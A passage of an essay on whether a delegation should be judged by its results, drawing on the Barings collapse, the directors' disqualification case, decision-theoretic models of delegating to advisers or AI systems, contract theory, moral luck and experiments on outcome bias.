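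Meanwhile, London kept sending money. The Independent put the total at £742 million, more than double the bank's capital, and found no sign that anybody had checked what Leeson was using it for. On 5 January 1995, SIMEX asked Barings' Singapore office about a $100 million discrepancy in margin payments and named account 88888. Six days later, a SIMEX official wrote to Jones because the answer had been unsatisfactory. The Independent reported that later that month the auditors Coopers & Lybrand found a $75 million shortfall in the Singapore business that trading losses could not explain.

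Managers in London could have learned of the account without SIMEX, because Leeson had removed it from the trading reports but not from the file of margin payments. *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*, a news article on the Singapore government's inquiry, reports that London received margin details for all the Singapore trades every day.

### False profits and a possible lucky recovery

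The profits Leeson reported were false rather than lucky. When the intern clicked on the right fare, Ruth really got a refundable ticket. Barings never had the profits shown in the switching account, because the losses in account 88888 equalled or exceeded them. Someone who judges a delegation only by its results would also say that this one was failing, once he knew the true figures. The false profits therefore don't support the claim that luck is not enough.

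The Barings case weakens a practical argument for judging by results, that results are easy to check. Ruth can read the airline's confirmation in a minute, whereas Barings got its figures from a back office that Leeson ran. Supervision would have made a good result more likely and also let the bank find out what the result was.

According to Leeson, he also had one good result that was real. *How account 88888 sank Britain's oldest bank*, a set of extracts from his memoir, describes a market rise in July 1993 that turned a hidden loss of £6 million into a profit. He was overjoyed that night, but the following Monday he started using account 88888 again.

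If this happened, it is the lucky success that the thesis needs. For a weekend, the bank would have had no loss in the hidden account, although its managers had done nothing to bring that about. Leeson had kept increasing his position as the losses grew, and Brown and Steenbeek explain why such a strategy can look like skill. Suppose a gambler bets £1 million on a fair coin and doubles the stake after each loss, stopping when he wins or after six losses in a row. In 63 cases out of 64 he ends £1 million ahead. In the other he loses

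$$1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63$$

million pounds. On average he gains nothing, yet most people who watched him play once would see him win. Brown and Steenbeek found that trading volumes and prices in the markets Leeson used suggest that someone, probably Leeson, was following a doubling strategy. A recovery in July 1993 would therefore have been poor evidence that he could trade, and no evidence that Barings was supervising him properly.

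The evidence for the recovery is weak. Treasury Today repeats the story but relies on the memoir. Brown and Steenbeek state that Leeson always recovered his losses until October 1993, but they cite no source. Maitland Chambers calls the account "consistently loss-making", and *Not Just One Man* claims that he always lost money. The Board's annual figures cannot settle the matter, because he could have been in profit in July and still £23 million down by December. A brief recovery is possible, but the main source for it is Leeson, who falsified the account's records for more than two years.

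Even if Leeson did recover the money, someone who judges by results could deny that this was a success, since Barings also wanted him not to speculate. This reply is stronger here than in the case of Ruth's credit card, because Barings had forbidden the trades, whereas Ruth had never mentioned the card. But the managers could not have learned from the balance that he had broken the rules. They would have had to look at how he reached it.

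### What directors keep when they delegate

In November 1998 Mr Justice Jonathan Parker decided *Re Barings plc (No 5)*, the main case against the bank's directors. The government wanted to ban three of them from managing companies: Andrew Tuckey, the deputy group chairman; Ronald Baker, who was responsible for Leeson's products; and Anthony Gamby. Under the Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986, a court must disqualify a director if the company becomes insolvent and his conduct makes him unfit to manage one. The University of Zurich's *Directors' Duties*, a teaching case study, sets out the judge's three propositions on delegation:

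- Directors have a continuing duty, collectively and individually, to know and understand the company's business well enough to do their job.
- They may delegate functions to people below them and trust those people's competence and integrity "to a reasonable extent", but they still have a duty to supervise.
- How much supervision they owe depends on the facts, including each director's role in management.

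Under the first proposition, a director has to understand the work he supervises. The judge called it a truism that a manager who doesn't understand a business cannot make informed decisions about it. The second proposition makes supervision part of delegating, much as a trustee has to keep an agent's work under review.

The judge found that Tuckey, Gamby and Baker had left Leeson in control of both offices, had never arranged an objective assessment of his activities despite the unusually high profits, and had never challenged his growing requests for money. He described Tuckey's conduct as "non-management". He disqualified Tuckey for four years, Gamby for five and Baker for six, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision.

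The test for unfitness doesn't require that a director's conduct caused a loss. The court can consider the case only if the company is insolvent, but it then judges what the director did in his actual role. This fits the principle behind the second half of the thesis, that a bad result does not make a delegation bad. Barings both delegated badly and lost the money, so it is not an example of that half.

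The test is also too lenient to define proper delegation. Incompetence must be of a high degree to make a director unfit, and the judge accepted that a director could breach a duty and still be fit to manage a company. A director who escapes disqualification may therefore still have delegated carelessly.

### Was the delegation defective before any loss?

On 1 July 1992, before account 88888 existed, anyone at Barings could have seen that Leeson would be checking his own trades. It was also unclear who was checking him. He later wrote that he had four bosses, and that his direct supervisor, Jones, had no interest in futures and mostly talked to him about football. Leeson had an obvious motive to blame his managers, but the South China Morning Post's *Barings management blamed for collapse* reports that Singapore's inspectors also found severe shortcomings in the group's reporting structure.

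The judge in the 2003 case against the auditors was less troubled by the two roles. He found that small brokers in Singapore usually combined them, and that this added very little to the risk of unauthorised trading. He was deciding what the auditors should have noticed, not whether Barings had organised its business well, but his finding makes it harder to call the delegation plainly defective from the start. A small office that only filled clients' orders may not have needed a separate head of settlement, as long as someone else monitored it.

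By early 1993 that justification no longer applied. Leeson was trading with the bank's own money, but he still ran the back office. A manager could have discovered the problem without knowing of any losses, by comparing the original reason for combining the roles with what Leeson was now doing. Losses had begun by then, but the arrangement would have been just as unsuitable without them.

Managers could have found other evidence by asking which clients the margin payments were for, or by asking SIMEX to confirm the bank's positions. On 24 February 1995, management thought that Barings had sold 30,112 more Nikkei contracts on SIMEX than it had bought. In fact, it had bought far more than it had sold.

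The 2003 judgment gives a rough idea of how the fault grew. The Singapore company had sued its auditors, Deloitte & Touche, for negligently approving its 1992 and 1993 accounts. The judge reduced the damages because the company was partly to blame:

| Period of the losses | Reduction for the company's own fault |
|---|---|
| November 1992 to mid-August 1993 | 50 per cent |
| Mid-August to December 1993 | 60 per cent |
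| January to April 1994 | 80 per cent |

Deloitte owed nothing for losses after April 1994, because by then Barings should have investigated both the money it was sending and Leeson's trading. These percentages reflect Leeson's own wrongdoing as well as poor supervision, because the judge counted his wrongdoing as the company's fault.

### The defence that he was making money

Managers could say that they trusted Leeson because his results were good, just as Helen trusted Peter. No director can examine every trade, and auditors had approved the Singapore accounts. The 2003 judge accepted that Deloitte could reasonably assume an account with a zero balance had no open positions. He found the firm negligent on two other points, but described its negligence as limited and technical. If trained auditors could reasonably miss part of the fraud, it may seem harsh to blame directors in London for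 missing it too.

But Helen could see whether Peter had brought the ship into port, while the Barings directors had only Leeson's figures. Those figures were too good for the arbitrage he was supposed to be doing, which carries little risk and normally earns little per trade. Yet according to Brown and Steenbeek, the group of businesses that included Leeson's made five times its planned operating profit in 1994. *Not Just One Man* adds that rivals with more capital and larger trading teams were not making money in the same way. Peter Baring, the chairman, told the Board's inquiry that he found the earnings "pleasantly surprising". Managers thought most of the switching profit came from Nikkei contracts, but the reported figures attributed about $7 million to those and $37.5 million to Japanese government bonds.

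How much a result should change a delegator's opinion of a delegate depends on what else could explain the result. A manager looking at Leeson's profits had at least two other explanations to rule out: that he was taking unauthorised risks and that the figures were wrong. Shale reports that the Singapore company's net profit rose from S$2 million in 1992 to S$20 million in 1993, and that this protected Leeson from interference instead of prompting more scrutiny.

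The defence is fairly good for 1992, when the business was small and the auditors had given no warning. It is much weaker after August 1994, by which time the internal auditors had warned that Leeson could override the controls. High profits were no reason to dismiss that warning, because he could override the controls however well he traded.

Brown and Steenbeek cite the Singapore inquiry's estimate that if Barings had stopped Leeson at the end of January 1995, it would have lost about a quarter of what it did and could probably have survived. Tuckey, Baker and Gamby would have supervised him just as badly up to that point, but without an insolvency the court could not have disqualified them under the same section of the Act.

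## Choosing an adviser: judging a delegation before and after the result

Someone at Barings could have called the delegation to Leeson unsuitable without knowing of any loss. That criticism requires a standard that doesn't depend on the result. Decision theorists have one, under which a person should delegate a decision when the delegate's choices have a higher expected value than the person's own. The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities.

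Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, use this standard to work out when people should hand decisions to AI systems, but the model fits human advisers too. Their simplest example has two possible states of the world. Let these be a dry summer and a wet one, and suppose that Irene has to plant a field before she knows which is coming. Chickpeas earn her £10,000 in a dry summer and lose her £10,000 in a wet one, and potatoes do the reverse. She thinks the two kinds of summer are equally likely. If £10,000 counts as 1, each crop has an expected value of

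$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 0$$

Irene could instead let an adviser, Owen, choose the crop. He wants her to make money, and he knows more about the weather. If the summer is going to be dry, he is 80 per cent confident that it will be dry. If it is going to be wet, he is 90 per cent confident that it will be wet.

| | The summer will be dry | The summer will be wet |
|---|---|---|
| Owen's confidence in a dry summer | 80% | 10% |
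| Value he expects from chickpeas | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 |
| Value he expects from potatoes | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| What he plants | Chickpeas | Potatoes |
| What Irene gets | 1 | 1 |

Irene doesn't know which opinion Owen holds, but she can see that he will plant the right crop either way. Delegating therefore has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, compared with 0 for making the choice herself.

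The 80 and 90 per cent are Owen's degrees of confidence, not the share of years in which he is right. He is right every year because he always considers the correct answer more likely, which is all that a choice between two crops requires. Irene cannot lose by delegating to him, so the example does not yet test whether a good delegation can end badly.

### When the right adviser plants the wrong crop

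Suppose now that the signs mislead Owen in one year out of ten, whichever summer is coming. In those years he holds the opinion that he would normally hold before the other kind of summer, and he plants the wrong crop. The expected value of delegating falls to

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$$

Irene should still delegate, although in one year out of ten she will lose £10,000 by doing so. In that year she has the same evidence about Owen and the same alternatives as in the other nine, so by the expected-value standard she delegates just as well.

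The standard needs two additions before it can define proper delegation. An adviser who is right only 60 per cent of the time is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to Irene, which is better than choosing for herself. But hiring that adviser is a bad choice if she could have hired Owen just as easily. Herrmann and colleagues allow for this by letting the delegator compare several delegates and pick the best.

The other addition is that the delegator's evidence must support the probabilities she uses. The model takes her own probabilities as given, so if Irene is convinced that a fortune-teller is right nine times out of ten, then by the same calculation she should hire the fortune-teller. As with Isaac Gaunt's trust in his broker, it is not enough that her belief is sincere.

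### Trusting an adviser with one decision or with all of them

Irene might be glad to let Owen choose the crop and still not want him to decide everything that depends on the weather. Herrmann and colleagues say that a delegator *values* a delegate if, for every possible decision, she expects his choice to be at least as good as any option she could pick herself. She *totally trusts* him if, whenever she learns that he expects some quantity to be at least *t*, she expects it to be at least *t* too:

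$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[X \mid \mathbb{E}(X) \geq t] \geq t \quad \text{for every quantity } X \text{ and every threshold } t$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ stands for her expectation and $\mathbb{E}$ for his. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) proved in *Deference Done Better* that a delegator values a delegate if and only if she totally trusts him. They compare this kind of deference to giving somebody power of attorney. She defers in this way if and only if she expects his estimates to be at least as accurate as her own on any reasonable measure of accuracy.

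Irene can trust Owen totally about the summer even if he goes wrong in 10 years out of 100. When he is 80 per cent confident that it will be dry, she should be 90 per cent confident. When he is 90 per cent confident that it will be wet, she should be 90 per cent confident too.

Now suppose he goes wrong in 15 years out of 100. Letting him choose the crop is still worth 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. But he has become slightly overconfident, because when he is 90 per cent sure of a wet summer, it turns out wet only 85 per cent of the time. An insurer offers Irene a policy that costs £1,200 and pays £10,000 if the summer is dry. Owen would buy it when he expects a dry summer and refuse it when he expects a wet one, since he would then value a 10 per cent chance of £10,000 at only £1,000. If Irene lets him decide, she can expect

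$$0.5 \times (0.85 \times £10{,}000 - £1{,}200) = £3{,}650$$

If she buys the policy, she can expect 0.5 × £10,000 − £1,200 = £3,800. She should leave the crop to Owen and decide about the insurance herself. In Herrmann and colleagues' terms, she has reason for *context-specific* delegation, which covers particular kinds of decision, but not for *universal* delegation, which covers all of them.

Total trust is sometimes compatible with overconfidence. *Local Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a forecaster who is sometimes 75 per cent confident of rain when the listener, on hearing this, would be only 70 per cent confident. At other times she is certain of rain, and those forecasts are better. It rains on 75 per cent of all the occasions when she is at least 75 per cent confident, so the listener does better by letting her place his bets than by placing them without hearing her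 forecast. He would do better still by hearing the forecast and then deciding for himself, so it can be wiser to consult an expert than to delegate to one when listening takes little time or effort.

Total trust is harder to justify when the delegate may want something different. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a delegator can value such a delegate only if, once she knew his beliefs and aims, she would agree with his preferences between any two acts. They do this by taking a pair of acts on which the two would disagree and constructing a decision in which only that disagreement matters. She would lose by delegating that decision, so she cannot want to delegate every decision to him. They suggest this helps explain why full automation might be unwise even with capable AI systems.

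For a limited task, a difference in values is one disadvantage among others. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and the delegator can open it and take its contents or leave it closed and get nothing. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. A delegate knows more, because he sees one of the two values that are not in the box. If he shared her aims, his choices would bring her about 2.33 on average. But he also has a private reason either to open the box, worth 4 to him, or to leave it closed, worth 3, and she doesn't know which. His choices then bring her only about 1.92 on average, so she should keep the decision. Herrmann and colleagues reach the same verdict with a scoring rule that also counts missed gains and avoided losses.

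They add a third factor, *reach*, the range of problems the delegate can take on. Suppose the delegate shares the delegator's beliefs and aims, but she has access to three boxes and he has access to those and two better ones. Her boxes are worth 0.67 on average and his are worth 1.9. He could charge her a fee of 1, which is a small conflict of interest, and she would still gain by delegating. Owen might likewise be worth hiring because he can buy seed at auctions closed to Irene, even if he is no better than she is at judging it. Reach can also do harm, since a delegate with access to worse options may take one.

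### A bad harvest as evidence

Irene knows how she chose Owen, but other people who judge her may not. Suppose her cousin Leo owns half the farm. He was abroad when she hired an adviser, and all he hears is whether the field made money. Half of the farmers he knows choose their advisers carefully and get the right crop 90 per cent of the time. The others choose carelessly and get it 60 per cent of the time. Out of 100 such farmers, he can expect these results:

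| | Right crop | Wrong crop |
|---|---|---|
| Careful choice of adviser | 45 | 5 |
| Careless choice of adviser | 30 | 20 |

Before the harvest, Leo should think it 50 per cent likely that Irene was careful. If he hears that she had the wrong crop, this falls to 20 per cent:

$$P(\text{careful} \mid \text{wrong crop}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = 0.2$$

If he hears that she had the right crop, it rises to 60 per cent:

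$$P(\text{careful} \mid \text{right crop}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 0.6$$

The failure changes Leo's opinion more than the success does, because careless farmers fail four times as often as careful ones but succeed two-thirds as often. If he called every farmer with the right crop careful and every farmer with the wrong crop careless, he would misjudge 35 out of 100, which is a lot but fewer than the 50 he would misjudge by tossing a coin. A critic who knows only the result and refuses on principle to use it is ignoring evidence.

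Leo could easily forget that the size of the effect depends on the share of careful farmers and the success rate of careless ones. If only one farmer in ten were careful, Irene's success would raise the probability that she was careful from 10 per cent to only about 14. Leo would therefore be wrong to reason that careful farmers usually succeed, Irene succeeded, and so she was probably careful. Logicians call the non-probabilistic version of this mistake affirming the consequent. The psychologists John Hershey and Jonathan Baron had objected that research had not established that judging by outcomes is a bias. Lipshitz (1995) replied in *Judgment by Outcomes* that their objection rested on a probabilistic form of the fallacy. The calculation with 100 farmers avoids the fallacy because it includes both figures.

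Now suppose that Leo was at the farm all along. He watched Irene call Owen's former clients, compare his past forecasts with the weather, and agree with him on what he could decide alone. Leo is certain that she was careful, and when the crop fails he should remain certain:

$$P(\text{careful} \mid \text{full record, wrong crop}) = \frac{1 \times 0.1}{1 \times 0.1 + 0 \times 0.4} = 1$$

If he had watched her pick a name from an advertisement without checking anything, the probability would be 0, and a record harvest would not change it. Once he has observed the delegating act in full, he can learn nothing more about its quality from the result. In the experiments in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told raters that they had all the relevant information available to the decision-maker, so the raters could not defend their judgments by saying that the result was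 evidence of the decision's quality.

"In full" is a demanding condition, though, because Leo has to know both what Irene knew and what a careful person would have concluded from it. If he saw the references but cannot tell good ones from bad, a failed crop is still some evidence that they were bad and that Irene should have noticed.

Even when the result is no longer evidence about Irene, it is still evidence about Owen, which she needs to decide whether to hire him again. In an extended version of the paper on misalignment, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) treat repeated delegation as a learning problem, in which the delegator tries both delegating and deciding for herself and gradually favours whichever works better. In their preliminary simulations, the delegator usually learned the right policy. They warn that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise, and a farmer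 who could lose her land in one bad summer would be foolish to learn about advisers that way.

### When should pay depend on results?

If Leo pays Irene to manage the farm, he has to decide whether her pay should depend on the harvest. The economist Bengt Holmström studied this kind of problem in *Moral hazard and observability* (1979). Leo cannot see whether Irene makes the effort to check advisers. If she dislikes risk and he doesn't mind it, a fixed salary would be the best way to share the risk, but it would give her no reason to check advisers.

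In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström gives the solution for a case with two levels of effort. Let $s(x)$ be Irene's pay after result *x*, and $u'$ the value to her of an extra pound. Let $f_H(x)$ be the probability of that result if she is careful and $f_L(x)$ its probability if she is careless. The best contract that makes her careful satisfies

$$\frac{1}{u'(s(x))} = \lambda + \mu\left(1 - \frac{f_L(x)}{f_H(x)}\right)$$

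where λ and μ are positive constants, which depend on what it takes to make her accept the job and do it carefully. The result affects her pay only through the ratio $f_L/f_H$, which measures how strongly it points to carelessness. With Leo's figures, the ratio is 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 for the right crop and 0.4/0.1 = 4 for the wrong one. If Irene's utility is the logarithm of her pay, the left-hand side is simply her pay, so she gets λ + μ/3 after a success and λ − 3μ after a failure. The deduction is nine times as large as the bonus, but a careful manager earns the bonus nine times as often.

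Holmström points out that in the model there is "nothing to infer" about Irene from her results, because Leo knows when he offers the contract that it will make her careful. When the crop fails and he reduces her pay, he is penalising someone he knows did her job. He has to, because if he always forgave failure she would have no reason to be careful. As with the school that has to pay for a contractor's negligence, her loss of pay does not show that she delegated badly.

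Under Holmström's informativeness principle, a further piece of information is worth adding to such a contract if and only if it reveals something about what the person did that the existing information does not. In his 1979 paper he applies this to sharecropping. If a natural disaster destroys the crop, the farm workers should not be held responsible for the result, beyond the share of the risk it was sensible for them to bear. In the lecture he considers an insured householder whose precautions make a burglary less likely but do not affect how much a burglar takes. The householder should pay a fixed amount after a burglary, however large the loss, because the size of the loss adds no information about the precautions. Similarly, if hail doubles the loss on Irene's failed crop, Leo has no further reason to think that she chose Owen carelessly.

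The principle also covers the case in which Leo watches her choose. He can then pay her a fixed salary on condition that she checks her advisers properly. Since he has already seen how careful she was, the harvest adds no information about that, and he has no reason to tie her pay to it except to share risk.

Real contracts can follow this advice only up to a point. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2017), in *The Value of Performance Signals Under Contracting Constraints*, show that even informative signals can have no value when the contract cannot adjust pay in response, for instance because Irene's pay is already at the legal minimum. Holmström thinks it would generally be a mistake to remove the effects of oil prices entirely from oil executives' pay, because that would distort their investment decisions. Those executives gain from price rises they did not cause, for reasons that have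 little to do with whether they deserve it.

### Evidence of a good delegation, or part of one?

If Leo thinks less of Irene's choice after a bad harvest, he may be treating the harvest as evidence that she chose badly, or he may think that a bad harvest is part of what makes a choice bad. One way to find out is to show him the full record of how she hired Owen. Suppose he reads it and agrees that she could not have chosen better. If the harvest was only evidence to him, his opinion of her choice will recover, because the record is better evidence. If he still thinks less of her choice, he is judging it partly by the harvest itself.

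Another sign is that, as Holmström notes, higher output sometimes indicates lower effort. Suppose careful farmers earn £4,000 in a bad year and £12,000 in a good one, while careless farmers earn £2,000 and £10,000. If Irene earns £10,000, Leo can infer that the year was good and that she was careless. If she earns £4,000, he can infer that she was careful. Someone who thinks profits are part of what makes a delegation good would have to count the £10,000 in her favour, even while admitting that it shows she was careless.

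The best reason to look at results is that they are evidence, but this doesn't support the view that the result decides whether a delegation succeeded. If the result did decide this, the harvest would matter just as much to a critic who had seen everything, yet such a critic doesn't need evidence. A defender of the results view has to rely instead on the argument about Helen's voyage, that the delegator wanted the result and not just a good chance of it. Whatever the 0.8 probability, Irene, for example, will either gain £10,000 or lose it.

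As in Helen's case, one can grant that the whole affair failed and still deny that the loss makes Irene's choice worse. Possible results do help to make Owen a good adviser to hire, since expected value is calculated from them and their probabilities. But the calculation already included a failed crop, with a weight of 0.1, when Irene hired him. Judging her choice worse because the crop did fail would count that result twice.

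## Delegators blamed for bad luck: moral luck and the experiments

Marta and Colin each rent out a cottage that needs a new boiler. Each rings the number on a card in a shop window and hires the man who answers, without asking whether he is qualified to work with gas. Marta's fitter does the job properly, but Colin's leaves the flue loose, and Colin's tenant dies of carbon monoxide poisoning.

Most people would probably blame Colin more than Marta, although the two chose in the same way and neither knew anything about the man they hired. Unlike Leo when he heard only about the harvest, we know exactly how Marta and Colin chose, so the death adds nothing to our evidence. If Colin is more blameworthy than Marta, the difference is due to luck.

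### Nagel, Williams and their critics

Philosophers call this moral luck, after papers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel published in 1976. Nagel began with the principle that we can morally judge people only for what they control, which most people accept when they hear it. By that principle, Colin and Marta are equally to blame. But Nagel pointed out that we constantly break it. A driver who has neglected his brakes and kills a child will blame himself for the death. If no child had run into the road, he would have blamed himself only a little, for neglecting the brakes.

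Nagel objected to keeping the principle and blaming the unlucky driver no more than the lucky one, because the principle applies to more than results. Martin and Cushman (2016) list four kinds of moral luck: resultant, circumstantial, constitutive and causal. Resultant luck, which psychologists study most, is luck in how things turn out. But Colin was also unlucky in his circumstances, since a landlord whose boiler never fails has no chance to hire the wrong man. He also didn't choose his careless temperament or the earlier events that shaped it. Nagel argued that if we excuse people for everything they don't control, there will be almost nothing left to blame them for. He thought the problem might have no solution, and he did not conclude that luck ought to count.

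Williams gave results a more positive role. He imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint in Tahiti without knowing whether he has the talent. Williams thought that only success could justify this choice to the painter himself. Failure would show that he was wrong to go if he arrived and painted badly, but not if an injury on the journey ended his career before he could test his talent.

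Some delegations are like this, as when a publisher entrusts a popular series of novels to an unknown writer, betting on her talent. If she breaks her wrist, nobody finds out whether the bet was sound, but if she writes a dull book, the publisher has lost. Even then, whether he was right to bet on her seems to depend on the sample chapters he read beforehand. Williams was also writing about whether somebody can justify a choice to himself, which doesn't settle whether other people may blame him.

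Another of Williams's examples suits the second half of the thesis better. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. He will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander will not, and we would think less of him if he didn't. Suppose a third landlord, Sunita, checks her fitter's qualifications and references, but he makes a mistake that kills her tenant. Sunita would probably feel much as the driver does. That wouldn't show that she chose badly, and her friends would be right to tell her that it wasn't her fault.

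Critics of moral luck have tried to explain why Colin seems worse than Marta without accepting that he is. According to the philosopher Norvin Richards, luck affects what other people can know about us, not what we deserve. The death exposes Colin's carelessness, while Marta's stays hidden. This explains many real cases, but not one in which we know what both landlords did. On Michael Zimmerman's view, which covers that case too, Colin is to blame for *more things* than Marta (a careless choice and a death), but not to a greater degree.

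Susan Wolf adds that Colin ought to take responsibility for the death, which Marta has no occasion to do. He should face the tenant's family and try to make amends. If he refused because he had been no more careless than Marta, he would be missing something, even though he was right about the carelessness. But what he owes does not show how badly he delegated.

These replies deal with resultant luck, but they have implications that few people would accept. Zimmerman accepts that people who never hired anybody can be as blameworthy as Colin, if they would have done what he did in his place. But the thesis about delegation requires only that the quality of a delegating act does not depend on what happens afterwards. One can believe this without fully answering Nagel or deciding whether Colin is to blame for his temperament.

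### Rating a decision after an operation

Nagel and Williams relied on their own sense of how people judge, but psychologists have measured how people judge. In the first of their five experiments on outcome bias, Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3, for incorrect and inexcusable, to 3, for clearly correct. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8 per cent of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

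Across the seven pairs of matching cases, a success raised the rating by 0.70. The students rated the successful decision higher in 44 per cent of comparisons, the unsuccessful one higher in 9 per cent, and the two equally in the rest. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome *should* have affected their ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure. The ratings of the seven who said no still showed the bias.

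Another experiment comes closer to delegation. Baron and Hershey told 29 students that the physician chose the operation but the hospital's staff performed it, and that the physician had no control over which of them operated. The students also learned that no further information had been available beforehand. Yet they rated the decision 2.9 points higher after a success than after a failure, on a scale from −30 to 30, and predicted that the physician would be 3.4 points more competent, on a scale from 0 to 100. These effects are small, but Baron and Hershey had excluded the ratings of students who thought the outcome was relevant.

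They also tested whether people would delegate again to someone they had seen win or lose by chance. They asked 111 students to imagine that another student would choose between two packs of cards on behalf of both of them. A red card would win each of them $20 and a black card nothing. One pack was ordinary, and the other had an unknown mixture of red and black. The other student chose one pack and then the other, and either won both times or lost both times. Before and after hearing this, the participants said whether they would let the other student make two more choices for them, and at what price.

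| Order of the packs, and result | More willing to delegate | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown pack first, won twice | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Unknown pack first, lost twice | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| Ordinary pack first, won twice | 5 | 0 | 22 |
| Ordinary pack first, lost twice | 2 | 8 | 16 |

The top two rows are the most informative. Drawing a red card from the unknown pack is some evidence that it contains many red cards, so a student who won with it should have chosen it again, while one who lost with it was right to switch. The losing student therefore made the better decisions, but participants became less willing to rely on him. However, 67 of the 111 did not change their minds, so outcome bias is a tendency that not everyone shows.

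The first experiment had a small sample of twenty students. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it online with 692 people. They compared separate groups, so participants were less likely to guess what the experiment was about or to repeat an earlier answer. Outcomes again affected how people rated the decisions.

### Paying for the roll of a die

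People may give ratings without much thought when no money is at stake. Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini (2013), in *Why Blame?*, used real money. In each round of their main experiment, which had 304 participants, a delegate chose between a certain payment and a lottery on behalf of a delegator, for example between $9 and a 25 per cent chance of $30. The experimenters then rolled a die in front of everyone, so the delegator learned what the lottery would have paid even if the delegate had turned it down. The delegator could then divide up to $15 of the experimenters' money between the delegate and a randomly chosen third person.

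After adjusting for the delegator's own winnings and for how good the choice had looked beforehand, Gurdal and colleagues found that a delegate who had chosen the lottery received about $4.42 more if it won than if it lost. A delegate who had chosen the certain payment received $1.67 less if the lottery would have won. The delegator then earned the same amount however the die landed, so she was paying him less because of a prize she might have had.

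Delegators gave the third person more when they gave the delegate less, so a bad mood alone does not explain their behavior. They also took some account of the quality of the choice, paying roughly 50 cents more for each extra dollar of expected value. In further experiments with 250 other participants, delegators had to pay with their own money. The effect after a safe choice shrank to between $0.79 and $1.07, but it did not fade over 25 rounds.

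Investors in a Dutch experiment also rewarded delegates for luck. At Tilburg University, 67 students each had 100 points, which a delegate could divide between a safe asset and a risky one that paid off one time in three. The investor saw the division and could reward the delegate with up to 100 points of her own. Investors who knew the result gave an average of 28.8 points after a success and 10.5 after a failure. Those who had to decide before knowing the result gave almost the same in both cases, 18.7 and 18.9.

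In a later experiment in Heidelberg, investors first told the delegate what strategy they wanted, from "very conservative" to "aggressive growth". On average, they were more satisfied with delegates who disregarded the request and won than with delegates who followed it and lost. This is nearly the reverse of what the thesis recommends. Delegates could have honestly misunderstood the labels, which may have made investors more forgiving, but that doesn't explain why investors were harder on delegates who followed the request and lost.

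Gurdal and colleagues deny that such blame is irrational. They extend Holmström's argument for paying by results to a delegate who investigates a risky option before deciding whether to take it. The best contract pays him nothing extra when the option he rejected would have done better, because a good investigator would more often have noticed. It should also pay him more for choosing a winning lottery than for avoiding a losing one if a win was unlikely. With a probability *p* of winning, the ratio of the two payments is

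$$\frac{w(\text{chose the lottery, it won})}{w(\text{refused the lottery, it lost})} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

For a lottery that wins a quarter of the time, the ratio is three. In the main experiment the ratio fell as *p* rose, as the contract requires, but the evidence for this was weaker in the experiments where delegators used their own money.

On this account, people bring a sensible habit from ordinary life into a laboratory where it doesn't apply. This plausibly explains the habit, and may be a good reason for a society to have it, but it does little to justify a particular delegator's judgement of her delegate. He can't find out how a die will land, however carefully he investigates, so the roll is no evidence of whether he paid attention.

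### When the delegate takes the blame

In the experiments with money, delegators judged delegates. Other people also judge delegators, who may escape blame by pointing to the person they appointed. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested this with groups of four. Player A could split 20 points fairly, with 5 for each player, or unfairly, with 9 each for A and B and 1 each for the other two. A could also leave the decision to B, who could not refuse it. One of the two remaining players could then give up a point to deduct up to seven points from the others.

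When A delegated and B chose the unfair split, the players who lost out punished mainly B and almost spared A. Delegators seem to have expected this, since A was three times as likely to delegate when the others could punish as when they could not. The main version had 144 participants. The pattern held in a ten-round version with 96 participants, in which delegation became more common over time.

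In the main version 40 per cent of the Bs who received the decision chose the unfair split. Before any punishment, then, A could expect

$$0.4 \times 9 + 0.6 \times 5 = 6.6$$

points from delegating, compared with 5 from being fair. Some of these delegators may honestly have had no preference. Others presumably hoped that B would do what they did not want to be seen doing. The act was the same in both cases, and nobody had to explain it.

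Bartling and Fischbacher propose that people punish a player according to how much his action raised the probability of the unfair split. A raises it from zero to roughly 40 per cent by delegating when he could have been fair, and an unfair B raises it from there to certainty. This measure predicted punishment better than measures based on the outcome or on intentions. It also suggests why A should not escape punishment altogether. Delegating to a die with the same 40 per cent chance of an unfair split still spared A some punishment, but less than delegating to B did.

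How much blame shifts to the delegate may depend on what the delegator hands over. In *Shifting Blame?*, Garofalo and Rott studied decision makers who made the decision themselves but had a spokesperson announce it. Recipients of an unfair share punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson.

These games are a limited guide to Colin's case. B could have chosen fairly and decided not to, while Colin's fitter made a mistake. A's possible fault was wanting an unfair result, whereas Colin wanted a safe boiler but took too little care to get one. People who would excuse A because B chose freely might still hold Colin responsible for giving a dangerous job to someone he knew nothing about.

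### Two cases side by side

In the boiler example we can see both landlords at once, but in many experiments each participant reads only one story. Some read about a person whose carelessness did no harm, others read about one whose carelessness killed somebody, and the researchers compare the two groups. The group that reads about the death tends to assign more blame, but no participant has to say that two people who acted alike deserve different treatment.

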